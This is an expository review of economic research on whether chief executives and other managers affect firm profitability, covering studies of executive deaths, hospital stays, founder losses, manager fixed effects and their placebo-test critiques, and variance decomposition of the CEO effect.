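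Bennedsen and colleagues also studied firms whose chief executive had lost a close relative, and found that profitability fell by 0.7 points on average. The death of a child had the largest effect, followed by the death of a spouse, while the death of a mother-in-law had no detectable effect. The effect was about the same when the relative was younger than 16 or older than 75, so it cannot be explained by the firm losing a relative who worked there.

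A bereaved chief executive usually stays in the job but has less time and attention for it. The 0.7 points are therefore good evidence that the chief executive's work matters to profits, but little evidence of how well a successor would do that work, since nobody took over. The same limitation applies to Danish research on hospital stays.

In Italy, larger firms and those with more executives lost less from a death, whereas in Denmark firms of all sizes lost profitability. This apparent difference most likely arises because the Italian study includes the death of any executive, while the Danish study includes only chief executives. In a firm with 30 executives, the one who dies will seldom be the person in charge. The Italian result is therefore weak evidence that a large firm can easily do without its chief executive.

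### Founders in Norway and the United States

The losses are much larger when the person who dies founded the firm. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs. Small startups often closed. Larger ones mostly survived but grew less, and their sales were about 60 percent lower on average than they would otherwise have been. Monash Business School's summary of the research, *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, puts the sample at 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015 and defines an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10 percent of the firm at the start.

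An earlier version of the study, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), used 205 deaths of founders who owned more than half of their firms. Becker and Hvide matched each firm with a similar one that started in the same year. A founder's death reduced firm survival by about 25 percent, and the firms showed no sign of recovering after four or five years.

Becker and Hvide concluded that most of the loss came from losing the founder's own contribution, rather than from the disruption of a sudden handover, which might do this much damage to any young firm even if the successor were as able as the founder. They compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who had not. A sudden handover should hurt both kinds of firm, but the founders' deaths did far more harm.

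Some of the harm after a majority owner's death may come from the change of owner, because the shares pass to heirs who may have neither the skill nor the wish to run a company. A hired chief executive's death does not change who owns the firm. Becker and Hvide found that bankruptcies doubled after a founder's death, so heirs were not just closing sound businesses they did not want. Firms with a relative among the original owners also seemed to cope better than others, although there were few of them. Neither result rules out harm from the change of owner. The damage was smaller when the founder had provided money but did not work at the firm, which suggests that the founder's work was a large part of what was lost.

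Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, used US census and tax records to find a much larger sample of about 25,000 startups in which a member of the first-year team had died at 60 or younger. They paired each with a startup of the same age, industry, state and legal form whose team was similar in size and average age.

The records don't identify founders, so for corporations, Choi and colleagues counted the three best-paid people in the first year as founders, provided they had been there from the first quarter. For businesses with a sole proprietor, they counted the owner and the two best-paid employees. They called everyone else employed in the first year an early joiner. Some of these "founders" must have been well-paid employees, which probably makes the estimated loss from a founder's death too small.

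| Who died | Age of firm | Change in employment | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0–5 years | −25% | −29% |
| Founder | 6–11 years | −24% | −28% |
| Early joiner | 0–5 years | −6% | −6% |
| Early joiner | 6–11 years | −10% | −10% |

These averages include firms that closed. Startups were about 26 percent more likely to close within a year of losing a founder, and 2 percent more likely after losing an early joiner. Among firms that survived, employment fell by 6.9 percent after a founder's death and by 3.5 percent after an early joiner's. Closures therefore account for much of the difference between founders and early joiners.

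The losses were still there ten years later. Choi and colleagues found a smaller loss for employees who had joined in the second year, and could no longer detect it after five years. They attribute the difference to organization capital, meaning a firm's routines, working relationships and unwritten knowledge. The first team creates much of this, and some of it leaves with them. Consistent with this explanation, the loss was larger in small teams, where each member presumably held more of it, and in industries that sell mainly to other businesses and depend on relationships with particular customers.

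### Whether firms outgrow their founders

The evidence is mixed on whether founders become easier to replace as a firm matures and other people learn how it works. In the 2015 version of their paper, Becker and Hvide found large effects in firms up to seven years old and weaker ones after that. With the larger sample, according to Monash Business School, firms more than eight years old still suffered a severe and lasting fall in sales. In the United States, the loss from a founder's death was almost the same in the two age groups, and the loss from an early joiner's death grew with the firm's age. Sauvagnat and Schivardi found no effect of firm age in Italy.

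Firm age matters more in the comparison between startups and established firms. The Italian firms, about 18 years old on average, and the Danish firms recovered within five years, while the US startups had not recovered after ten. But the startups lost members of their original teams, whereas the Italian firms mostly lost salaried executives. The contrast between first-year and second-year employees suggests that having helped to build the firm matters more than how young the firm is. A founder who still runs a company after 12 years may therefore be nearly as hard to replace as at the beginning, but there is little evidence here about companies much older than that.

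A death removes good and bad founders alike and gives nobody a chance to prepare, whereas investors can choose which founders to replace and when. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) studied such replacements at US startups funded by venture capital. In a simple comparison, startups that replaced a founder did worse, possibly because investors step in when a startup is already in trouble.

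To get around this, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor. Fourteen states changed their rules between 1995 and 2016, altering how many outside executives were available. Looking only at the replacements caused by these changes, Ewens and Marx found that replacing the founder improved performance.

This is consistent with the studies of deaths, because founders can be very hard to replace on average even if some of them hold their firms back, and investors are more likely to replace those. The estimate applies to startups where the supply of outside candidates determined whether investors replaced the founder, so it gives no reason to replace a founder whom investors would keep regardless of that supply. As in Italy, though, the effect of replacing a leader depended on who else was available.

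### From small firms to large listed companies

The size of these losses does not apply to a large listed company. The median Italian firm had assets of about €9 million, and a startup with a handful of employees may close when the only person who knew the customers dies. In the Italian study, firms with a single executive lost far more than firms with several. In a market with four executives, the estimates imply that ROA falls by about 5.3 points at single-executive firms and 1.6 points at the others. A large company has many executives who know the business and can keep it running during a search. Among listed US firms, too, the smallest lost the most after sudden deaths.

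The dependence on successors probably carries over to large companies, because any firm has to choose from the people it can get. But large US companies mostly promote from within, so their supply consists mainly of their own senior managers, and a count of executives in nearby firms measures it poorly. A company that has trained three plausible successors has a good supply wherever its headquarters are, and even a company in New York has a poor one if its chief executive has driven out every rival.

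The local supply of executives may still matter to some large companies. Sauvagnat and Schivardi found that even the best-paid executives of listed US firms move within the same area and industry more often than chance would predict. They also cite Fee and colleagues, who found that when boards chose to replace the chief executive, company policy changed more at firms headquartered in thick markets. That is evidence about policy, not profit, and none of these studies counts how many people could run a particular large company. Directors have to estimate that number themselves, and if their estimate is too low, they will overestimate how hard their chief executive is to replace.

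## What happens while a chief executive is in hospital

A chief executive who goes into hospital usually keeps the job and returns after a few weeks. Economists can therefore use hospital stays to study what a firm loses while its chief executive is absent or weakened, rather than how it does under a successor.

Losing a chief executive temporarily can have very different effects from replacing one permanently. If nobody else at a firm may approve a large order, the order waits however good the chief executive is, and the customer may go elsewhere. A month without a mediocre chief executive can therefore hurt a firm that could easily find a permanent replacement. An outage of an AI service similarly tests the effect of a temporary loss, because users get the same service back afterwards.

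### Danish hospital records

In *Do CEOs Matter? Evidence from Hospitalization Events* (2020), Bennedsen and colleagues combined the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 with the hospital records of their chief executives. Danish firms must tell the authorities who their chief executive is, and a national register records the length and diagnosis of each hospital stay. The government pays for more than 95 percent of hospital spending, so medical bills are unlikely to explain a fall in profits.

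Hospital stays are also far more common than deaths. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an early draft of the same research by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, used a smaller sample, in which chief executives spent at least a day in hospital in 6.5 percent of yearly observations and died in 0.2 percent.

The basic model is

profitability = usual level for this chief executive at this firm + effects of the year, the industry and firm size − c × days in hospital

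Profitability here means operating return on assets. The first term is a separate constant for each pairing of a chief executive and a firm, and it absorbs anything lasting about the two, including the chief executive's ability. The model therefore compares years in which a chief executive was in hospital with healthier years of the same person at the same firm, so the comparison isn't distorted if better firms attract better leaders.

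A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered the firm's profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of the average. That implies an average of about 8.6 percent, so a typical firm would earn 8.1 percent in the year of the illness, or $50,000 less profit on assets of $10 million. Bennedsen and colleagues also found that investment and asset growth fell and that financial distress became more likely.

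This is less surprising for a ten-day hospital stay than it may seem, because people miss work for much longer than they are in hospital. Employees who had spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 days of work a year, compared with seven for those who had not been in hospital.

The loss does not seem proportional to the length of the stay. According to a summary by INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen teaches, stays of five to seven days reduced profitability by 7 percent in the year of the illness, and stays of ten days or more reduced it by one percentage point. Seven percent of average profitability is 0.6 percentage points, more than the basic model predicts for ten days. In the 2012 draft, stays of up to four days made no detectable difference. Perhaps colleagues can put off decisions for a few days but not a month.

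Rettl, Schandlbauer and Trandafir (2025), in *Employee health and firm performance*, estimated that a severe flu season among a Danish firm's employees lowers its operating return on assets by 0.15 points, which they equate to the effect of a three-day hospital stay by the chief executive. This comparison assumes that the loss is proportional to the length of the stay, which is doubtful for so short a stay. But if a stay of five to seven days lowers the return by 0.6 points, the chief executive's illness can do about four times as much damage as a severe flu season among the whole staff.

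When other senior managers went into hospital, profitability fell by about half as much as it did for chief executives. This suggests that a firm would suffer much of the same loss if any senior person were suddenly away, so Bennedsen and colleagues' conclusion that chief executives are "unique" is too strong.

The losses were larger when the chief executive was young or highly educated, and in fast-growing firms and industries with well-educated employees. They were also large in family firms and firms without a board, where one person tends to hold most of the power. Staff may also work less hard while the boss is away. *Public Sector Leadership* (Bennedsen, Tsoutsoura and Wolfenzon, 2019) used the hospital stays of Danish public-sector leaders to show that leaders affect how often their employees are absent.

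### Whether the absence caused the loss

Long hospital stays and poor profits could coincide for reasons other than the chief executive's absence. The chief executive of a thriving firm may hurry back to work, while one with less to do may take longer to recover. Long stays would then be more common in bad years, and the model would overestimate how much these stays reduce profits.

To deal with this, Bennedsen and colleagues used each chief executive's diagnosis to predict the length of the hospital stay, then estimated how profitability changed with the predicted days instead of the actual ones. In the 2012 draft, they sorted illnesses into 99 diagnoses and based each prediction on the share of all Danish patients with that diagnosis who stayed at least ten days. Economists call this share an instrumental variable. A busy chief executive can leave hospital early, but that has practically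 no effect on how long other Danes with the same illness stay.

The length of hospital stays differs enough between diagnoses for this method to work. Among the chief executives in the draft, 33 percent of those in hospital for tumours stayed ten days or more, compared with 8 percent of those with diseases of the urinary and genital organs.

The results held up with the instrument. But an illness that keeps people in hospital for a long time also tends to leave them weak and worried for months afterwards, and the method attributes all the resulting harm to the firm to the predicted days in hospital. The results are therefore better evidence that a chief executive's serious illness hurts the firm than of how much harm each day in hospital does. In the draft, the estimates from this method were larger than the others and much less precise.

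Bennedsen and colleagues also checked whether failing businesses were making their chief executives ill. Their results held when they kept only illnesses that medical researchers do not consider stress-related, and they found no sign that firms were already doing worse before their chief executives went into hospital.

Chief executives might also put off treatment until the firm needs them less. Because the accounts are annual, choosing a quiet month for a hip operation would hardly affect the results, but waiting for a quiet year would. But the results were similar for the deadliest diseases alone, for which few people would delay treatment.

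Hospital stays also made chief executives more likely to leave their jobs, but profitability fell by a similar amount at firms that kept the same person, so changes of leader do not seem to explain the loss. Firms did not hire or dismiss unusual numbers of senior managers around the time of a stay, though such records would not show a deputy informally taking over the chief executive's meetings. If many deputies did so, having nobody do the chief executive's work would reduce profitability by more than estimated.

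Given these checks, the chief executives' illnesses probably caused most of the loss. The checks can't distinguish the effect of their absence from the effect of their working below full strength in the weeks after they returned.

### Chief executives' health in Sweden

Most illnesses never put a chief executive in hospital. In *CEO Health*, Keloharju, Knüpfer and Tåg (2023) used Swedish registers to study milder conditions as well. A 2020 draft, *CEO Health and Corporate Governance*, describes the data, which cover hospital stays, specialist treatment and prescriptions for about 25,000 people who served as chief executives between 2006 and 2015. The researchers combined each person's conditions into an index of how much sick leave people with those conditions typically take.

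Chief executives were much healthier than the general population, especially mentally. At smaller firms, performance was 6 percent lower, relative to the average, when the chief executive's mental health was one standard deviation worse. That is close to the Danish estimate for a ten-day hospital stay, but it is weaker evidence of causation, because a failing firm may make its chief executive anxious or depressed. Keloharju and colleagues found that the job had no discernible effect on chief executives' health. This makes it somewhat less likely that poor performance explains the link, though an average over all years could hide the effect of a very bad year.

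In the 2020 draft, the researchers found no statistically significant link between chief executives' health and operating performance. They argued that health problems among chief executives probably cost firms less in total than the Danish hospital stays suggest, since most chief executives never become that ill.

Chief executives' health was more clearly related to decisions that need their personal involvement. Firms whose chief executive's health was one standard deviation worse were 6 to 7 percent less likely to make an acquisition or open a plant. This fits the fall in investment at the Danish firms, although fewer acquisitions do not necessarily hurt shareholders.

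### From an absence to a replacement

The Danish result can't be scaled up to estimate the loss from a longer absence. If ten days in hospital reduce profitability by 0.5 points, a year would reduce it by 18 points, more than twice what these firms normally earn. Danish firms whose chief executive died lost only 1.7 points. The calculation overstates the loss because each day in hospital goes with about six days away from work, and because somebody else takes over after a death.

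Comparing the losses per day of absence makes more sense. Under the basic model, a five-day stay leads to a loss of 0.25 points. If the 32 extra days of absence are working days, they make up about a seventh of a working year, so at the same rate a full year's absence would lead to a loss of about 1.7 points, the same as a death. INSEAD's figure for stays of five to seven days implies a loss of about 4 points for a full year. A firm therefore seems to lose at least as much per day while its chief executive is absent as it does under a successor after a death, and perhaps more than twice as much. The comparison is rough because the absence figures describe employees in general. If chief executives return to work sooner than other people, the loss per day of absence is larger.

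A planned replacement should cost a firm less than a chief executive's death, as retirements did in Italian markets with few executives. So an unplanned absence with no authorised deputy may well cost more per day than a planned replacement. A successor can make decisions, but when a chief executive is ill, colleagues may have no authority to decide and no idea when the chief executive will return.

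The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but the large losses at family firms and firms without a board are consistent with it. A firm that does badly during its chief executive's illness may simply have nobody ready to stand in. Investors seem to value having a replacement prepared. In *Does CEO Succession Planning (Disclosure) Create Shareholder Value?*, McConnell and Qi (2022) found that share prices rose when US companies described their succession planning in depth in documents sent to shareholders, though those documents may have contained other good news.

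A hospital stay is also too short to show the effects of whatever a chief executive changes slowly. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO behavior and firm performance*, studied 1,114 chief executives in six countries and found that a new one takes three years to make a difference. The chief executive's earlier choices of products, markets and senior staff remain in force during a month in hospital. In the 2012 draft of the Danish research, profitability was still lower in the year after a stay, though by less, and there was no significant effect a year later. The hospital estimates may therefore greatly understate the value of an excellent strategist. They can also overstate the value of a bad one, because a month's absence disrupts the firm without undoing earlier mistakes such as a foolish acquisition.

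Most of the Danish firms were small or medium-sized and privately held. The 2012 draft by Bennedsen and colleagues included only firms that at some point had at least 20 employees, $5 million in assets and $10 million in sales, and their average sales were about $25 million. Larger companies probably cope better. The Swedish link between mental health and performance was for smaller firms, and Rettl and colleagues found that flu did less damage in larger firms, which can reassign staff to cover for the sick. Aarhus University's *When the CEO gets a divorce* describes a similar pattern among 9,147 Danish companies. Some of the worst losses were at companies with 10 to 49 employees, where operating return on assets fell by 21 percent. Divorce is a less convincing test than illness because a failing business can also strain a marriage.

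Evidence from listed companies is harder to interpret. *Shareholder wealth reaction to officer leave of absence announcements* reports that 104 firms lost an average of 4.9 percent of their share value when they announced that a senior officer would take leave. That is nearly five times the average fall after a chief executive's sudden death, although a temporary absence should cost less than a permanent one. Investors were probably reacting to what they thought the leave revealed, such as a grave illness or undisclosed trouble at the company.

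## Following managers from one firm to another

When a manager changes employers, economists can compare how the same person does at two firms. If profits are unusually high at the old firm and then at the new one, the manager probably contributed to them. If the high profits continue at the old firm but don't appear at the new one, they were probably due to the old firm itself. Unlike a month in hospital, several years at each firm are also long enough for slow decisions about products, debt and acquisitions to take effect.

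To find the part of a firm's results that travels with a person, economists estimate an equation of this form:

outcome = firm effect + year effect + controls + manager effect + error

The outcome is a figure such as return on assets or debt for one firm in one year. The firm effect is a constant for each firm that captures whatever stays the same there, such as a valuable brand. The year effect captures booms and recessions that hit all firms alike. The controls are firm characteristics that change over time, such as size. The manager effect is a constant for each person that applies at every firm where that person works. The error contains everything else, including luck.

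### Why the manager has to move

Suppose Anna runs firm A, which has an ROA of 10 percent, and Ben runs firm B, which has an ROA of 6 percent. The gap of 4 points may exist because A is a better firm, because Anna is a better manager, or for both reasons. More years of the same data don't help, because Anna and firm A always appear together. Then the two managers swap jobs:

| | ROA under Anna | ROA under Ben |
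|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10% | 7% |
| Firm B | 9% | 6% |

Leaving luck aside, each firm earns 3 points more under Anna than under Ben, and firm A earns 1 point more than the other firm under either manager. So the managers accounted for 3 points of the original gap and the firms for 1. We still can't tell whether Anna is unusually good or Ben unusually bad, because the comparison measures only the difference between them.

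Real managers rarely swap jobs, so the regression builds the comparison from the other people who ran the two firms. An executive who stays at one firm for the whole period adds nothing to this comparison. One who is there for only some of those years could in principle be compared with predecessors and successors, but the estimate would then include the effects of anything else that happened to the firm in the same years. In *Managing with Style*, the study that made this method popular, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) therefore estimated effects only for managers who had worked at two or more firms.

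That rule excludes chief executives who rose through a single company and founders who never worked as senior executives elsewhere. Bertrand and Schoar found that 48 percent of the chief executives in their data on listed US firms had been promoted from within, compared with the 72 percent that Cziraki and Jenter found in the S&P 500.

### How much manager effects seemed to explain

Bertrand and Schoar started from lists of the chief executives of the 800 largest US firms between 1969 and 1999, and of the five best-paid executives at 1,500 listed firms from 1992. They found slightly more than 500 managers who had spent at least three years at each of two firms. About 600 firms had employed these managers. Only 117 of the managers moved from one chief executive job to another. The rest included finance chiefs and heads of divisions.

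For each outcome, Bertrand and Schoar first estimated the equation without manager effects, then added them and checked how much the fit improved. They judged fit by adjusted R², the share of the variation that the equation accounts for, reduced according to the number of terms it uses.

| Outcome | Adjusted R² without manager effects | With effects for chief executives | With effects for all executives |
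|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Operating cash flow ÷ assets | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends ÷ earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Research spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Overheads ÷ sales | 46% | 83% | 83% |

On average, manager effects raised the share of variation explained by more than 4 percentage points. Chief executives accounted for 2 of the 5 points that managers added for return on assets, and for none of the variation in debt. Other executives, mostly operations chiefs and heads of divisions, explained more of the variation in acquisitions than chief executives did. So even at face value, these results are more about senior management as a whole than about the chief executive.

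The differences between individual managers were large. In a sample where return on assets averaged 16 percent, a manager at the 25th percentile lowered it by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 75th raised it by about 3. That 6-point gap is more than three times what Danish firms lost after a chief executive's death. On acquisitions, a manager at the 25th percentile made about 0.5 fewer a year than expected, and one at the 75th made nearly 0.5 more.

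A manager might simply have been present during a good spell at one firm, so Bertrand and Schoar checked whether results at a manager's first firm predicted results at the second, after removing the firm and year effects and the controls. For each extra point of ROA at the first firm, ROA at the second was 0.31 points higher. The corresponding figures were 0.80 for dividends and 0.40 for debt.

Bertrand and Schoar also considered whether boards might hire managers to carry out changes that had already begun. They tested this by pretending that each manager had joined the second firm three years early and looking only at the years before the real arrival. The link between the two firms almost vanished, falling to 0.02 for return on assets. The changes evidently began after the manager arrived, though a board may decide on a new course and wait for the right person before starting it. They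 also noted that firms don't choose executives at random, and said they were not estimating a causal effect.

### Departures the board did not choose

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce used departures to find out whether managers impose their style on a firm or boards choose it. In *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), a summary of an early draft, they describe a sample of 8,615 US firms from 1990 to 2007. They looked for chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the firm, such as death or poor health, and added ordinary retirements in some tests. Jenter and colleagues put the number of deaths at 109.

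If chief executives each have their own style, an unplanned change of chief executive should alter the firm's policies. Some successors will borrow more than their predecessors and others less, so the average may not move, but the changes should be larger than usual in both directions. Fee and colleagues did not find larger changes after departures unrelated to the firm. In the early draft, asset growth, investment, debt and profitability showed no significant abnormal change.

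Policies did change more than usual after the other departures, many of which were the board's choice. The changes were larger when the board had a deeper pool of candidates. Fee and colleagues infer that boards know what kind of change they want and look for a manager who will make it. On this view, the new manager influences the firm, but the board could have hired another manager with similar plans.

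The lack of marked policy changes after a chief executive dies is weaker evidence that managers have no style of their own. A board that is happy with the firm's policies can appoint someone who agrees with them, and the policies will then stay the same even if other candidates would have changed them. The test also covers only 109 deaths, so it could miss moderate effects. Jenter and colleagues studied more deaths and found that changes in profitability varied unusually widely after the sudden ones.

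### How random assignments come to look like style

Fee and colleagues also attacked the statistics behind manager effects. Researchers usually decide whether a group of manager effects is real with an F-test, which compares what each manager term explains with what a meaningless term would be expected to explain:

F = (gain in R² ÷ number of manager terms) ÷ (unexplained share ÷ observations left over)

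R² here is the share of variation the equation explains, with no deduction for extra terms. The number of observations left over is the total minus the number of terms in the equation.

Suppose a study has 1,000 yearly observations and an equation with 300 terms, 100 of them for managers, and the equation leaves 27 percent of the variation unexplained. A meaningless term should explain about 0.27 ÷ 700 of the variation by chance, so 100 of them would raise R² by nearly 4 percentage points. F is the actual rise divided by this expected rise, so it would be about 1 if R² rose by 4 points and about 2 if it rose by 8. Chance would almost never produce an F of 2 in this study if each year's luck were independent of the last. Bertrand and Schoar's F for chief executives and ROA was 2.04.

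But a firm's luck tends to last. Profits can stay high for years because of a popular product, or low because of a new competitor. Suppose managers make no difference, luck moves a firm's ROA with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a manager spends five years at each of two firms. If every year brought fresh luck, good and bad years would largely cancel out, and the manager's ten-year average would have a standard deviation of 4 ÷ √10 ≈ 1.3 points.

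In the extreme case, each firm's luck stays the same for the manager's whole five years there. The manager then has two draws of luck instead of ten, so the standard deviation of the average is 4 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.8 points. Half of these irrelevant managers would appear to raise or lower ROA by at least 1.9 points. The firm effects would absorb some of this in practice, but an F-test that treats the ten years as independent observations will still find far too much style.

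*A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model* (Carow, 2024) describes how Fee and colleagues showed that the model can find manager effects where none exist. In the data, they randomly reassigned chief executives who had changed firms to other companies, and the manager effects remained statistically significant. The effects were also significant when they replaced the firms' real results with random numbers that drifted slowly from year to year, which no manager could have influenced.

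In *Revisiting managerial "style"* (2023), Jarosiewicz and Ross replicated Bertrand and Schoar's study and mostly found smaller and less significant effects. They then ran the placebo test on a larger scale, keeping each firm's actual history but moving the managers' periods of service to firms where they had never worked. The manager terms could therefore still fit the firms' runs of good and bad years. Carow reports that they did this for 14 outcomes and three types of executive, and found significant effects more often in the shuffled data than in the real data.

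Even the link between a manager's first and second firms was about as strong after the shuffling. Lasting luck at one firm shouldn't predict luck at an unrelated one, so some other feature of the procedure must be creating the link. Fee and colleagues had already found no evidence that managers' styles carry over between employers. Bertrand and Schoar did allow for errors that persist within a firm, and got similar results when they reduced each manager's time at a firm to a single average. But if managers who never worked at a firm seem to explain its results as well as those who did, the gains in adjusted R² are not good evidence that any manager mattered.

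### Whether the placebo test is too harsh

The placebo test can also be wrong. To see how often, Carow created 10,000 artificial datasets in which every person affected the firm's results. After shuffling, the effects were still statistically significant in 8,774 of them, which a researcher could have mistaken for proof that the original effects were spurious.

This happens mainly when few managers change firms. Shuffling managers who stay at one firm changes little if they all served in the same years, and their estimated effects can absorb differences that are due to the firms. Carow found that the size of the effects was a better guide than their statistical significance, since the share of variation they explained fell in 9,064 of the 10,000 datasets.

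Carow therefore recommends measuring how much shuffling reduces the explained share, and comparing this with the reduction in simulated data that have the same structure but contain real effects. He tried this on 4,076 members of the supervisory boards of 156 listed German companies. In the simulated data, shuffling reduced the explained share in 90 of 100 trials. In the real data, shuffling usually increased the share, and for return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' capital) it did so in all 100 trials. The directors' apparent effects on performance were therefore probably noise. This isn't very surprising, since the boards had 14 members on average, and one member can seldom do much alone.

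Carow's simulations give good reason not to treat every failed placebo test as decisive, but they don't restore confidence in Bertrand and Schoar's results. The test is least reliable when few people move, and Bertrand and Schoar estimated effects only for people who had moved. The original evidence for those effects is weak, even if nobody has proved that they are zero.

Some later work with the same method looks stronger. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) followed 1,683 managers who changed firms between 1992 and 2016 and studied their firms' beta, a measure of how strongly a share price moves with the market. Adding manager effects raised adjusted R² by 7.2 percentage points. They report that 43 percent of individual effects were statistically significant, when chance alone should produce about 5 percent, but Carow's simulations show that this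 comparison can mislead.

Their evidence on timing is more persuasive. When a firm hired a manager with a record of raising beta, its own beta rose at once and stayed higher, and the reverse happened with managers who had lowered it. But a board might choose a riskier strategy and a bolder manager at the same time. Schoar and colleagues found no sign that boards picked managers to suit rising or falling markets, which rules out only one version of that explanation. Beta measures risk, so a change in it doesn't show whether the firm became more valuable to shareholders.

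### Store managers and laboratory teams

The best evidence that individual managers matter comes from much lower in the hierarchy. *Managers and Productivity in Retail* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2023) studies thousands of shops belonging to two large retailers, one American and one British. Head office sets prices, brands and most policies, while store managers hire and schedule staff, keep the shelves full and motivate people. Managers often move between shops of the same company, and each shop's sales and costs are recorded separately. A manager therefore can't get credit for the strengths of the company, as a chief executive who moves between firms can.

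Metcalfe and colleagues estimated effects for 3,584 managers and 2,773 shops across the two retailers, correcting for the noise that comes from observing each manager for a limited time. Managers accounted for 25 to 35 percent of the variance in shops' productivity. Replacing a manager at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised productivity by 22 to 82 percent, depending on the group of shops. On average, this was like adding a fifth employee to a team of four.

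Retailers don't move managers at random either, and a shop's luck can last just as a company's can. But managers who had scored well on data from before the Covid-19 pandemic also did better than average during it, when shops faced very different conditions, which supports the estimates. Shops with better managers also used less energy, even after Metcalfe and colleagues adjusted for sales, shop size and weather. A lasting local advantage might explain some of the performance during the pandemic, but it is hard to see why it would reduce energy use.

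The size of the effect depends on the job. Metcalfe and colleagues cite research in which managers explained 9 percent of the variation in productivity at Italian social security offices and about 7 percent of production differences at car plants. Hospital managers had no measurable influence on health-related productivity. Shop managers may matter more because they deal with customers and can affect revenue, which the other studies did not use as a measure of output.

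In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of who gets which job by randomly assigning managers to several teams in a laboratory. After accounting for each member's own skill, they found that managers made a large difference to how well their teams did. People who wanted to be in charge performed worse than managers chosen at random.

So managers probably differ in ways that follow them from team to team. The effect of a chief executive is harder to measure, because each company has only one, each executive works at few companies, and results arrive years later, mixed with the effects of many other things. Chief executives also do a different job, setting the company-wide policies that a shop manager has to accept. The retail results make it more plausible that chief executives have a real effect, but they don't show how large it is.

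### Good managers who can still be replaced

If the spread in manager effects that Bertrand and Schoar estimated were entirely real, a firm's loss when a manager left would be that manager's effect minus the successor's, leaving aside disruption and pay.

A manager at the 75th percentile has an effect of +3 points. If that manager leaves and the firm hires another at the same level, it loses nothing. If it hires a median manager it loses 3 points, and if it hires one from the 25th percentile it loses 6. The spread between managers determines how large the loss could be, but the actual loss depends on who takes over.

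Retail store managers differed greatly, but on average they were easy to replace. Metcalfe and colleagues found that new managers were neither better nor worse than the ones they replaced, although they had spent less time at the company. At one of the retailers, productivity and sales fell before a manager left and recovered once the new one arrived.

The average can be zero even if some managers were hard to replace, because a shop that loses one of the company's best managers will usually get somebody worse, while a shop that loses one of the worst will usually get somebody better. A retailer with thousands of managers also has far more candidates at hand than a board choosing a chief executive.

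The firm must also be able to recognise a good manager. Metcalfe and colleagues found that most of what the retailers recorded about their managers, including tenure and pay, was not significantly related to how productive the managers were. If boards are no better than the retailers at spotting talent, a firm may fail to find an equally good replacement for an excellent chief executive even when one exists. The same difficulty should make boards less sure that their current chief executive is excellent.

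Manager effects can understate how hard someone is to replace, because they include only what a person carries to every employer. Suppose a founder adds 5 points to ROA at her own company, where she knows every customer and designed the product, but would add nothing anywhere else. The regression has no term for this fit between her and the company, and it can't estimate an effect for her unless she moves to another firm.

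## How much of the variation in firm performance goes with the chief executive

Most chief executives never run a second company, so economists can't compare their performance at two firms. Variance decomposition instead compares the successive chief executives of each firm. The share of the variation in firm performance that goes with them is called the CEO effect. Unlike manager effects, it includes whatever a chief executive achieves only because he or she suits one particular company.

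Lieberson and O'Connor published the first such study in 1972. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) reports that it covered 167 US firms from 1946 to 1965, and that leaders accounted for 14.5 percent of the variation in return on sales (profit divided by revenue). The share was much larger in soaps and toiletries than in shipbuilding. Many scholars cited the study as evidence that leaders have little influence, but Thomas (1988) argued that it showed the opposite. The 14.5 percent figure is hard to judge without knowing how such a number arises, how much of it is luck and what it is worth in profit.

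### Adding one factor at a time

The variation in question is variance, the average squared distance of each result from the overall average. An equation that predicts performance leaves errors, and the share of the variance it explains is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average)

Researchers start with an equation that has only a term for each calendar year. They then add terms for industries, firms and chief executives, in that order, and credit each group of terms with the rise in R² when they add it.

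Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, compared firms in three countries. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, present their figures for ROA as typical of this research:

| Terms in the equation | Variation explained | Credited to the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.6% | 3.6% |
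| Year and industry | 15.4% | 11.8% |
| Year, industry and firm | 34.5% | 19.1% |
| Year, industry, firm and chief executive | 47.9% | 13.4% |

The other 52.1 percent is unexplained. It comes from whatever changes from year to year under the same chief executive, such as a failed product or a strike.

The chief executive's 13.4 percent depends on the order. Suppose there are only two firms, each with two chief executives who serve equally long:

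| | ROA under the first chief executive | ROA under the second | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Firm B | 6% | 4% | 5% |

The overall average is 8 percent, and the squared distances from it add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. If the firms enter the equation first, it predicts 11 percent for A and 5 percent for B. It misses each of the four figures by 1 point, so the squared errors add up to 4. The firms therefore explain 90 percent of the variation, leaving 10 percent for the chief executives. If the chief executives enter first, the equation predicts every figure exactly, so they explain all of the variation, leaving none for the firms.

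Which order is closer to the truth depends on why A earns more than B, and the figures don't show why. The firm deserves the credit if A owns a valuable patent, but the chief executives deserve it if A has twice hired a better one than B did.

The order matters less in real data but still makes a large difference. Quigley and Graffin used 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 US firms between 1993 and 2012. Chief executives explained 18.0 percent of the variation in return on assets when they were added to the analysis last and 52.8 percent when they were added first. Researchers nearly always add them last, because a new chief executive inherits the industry and the firm. This choice is cautious because it credits the firm with any strength that all its chief executives share.

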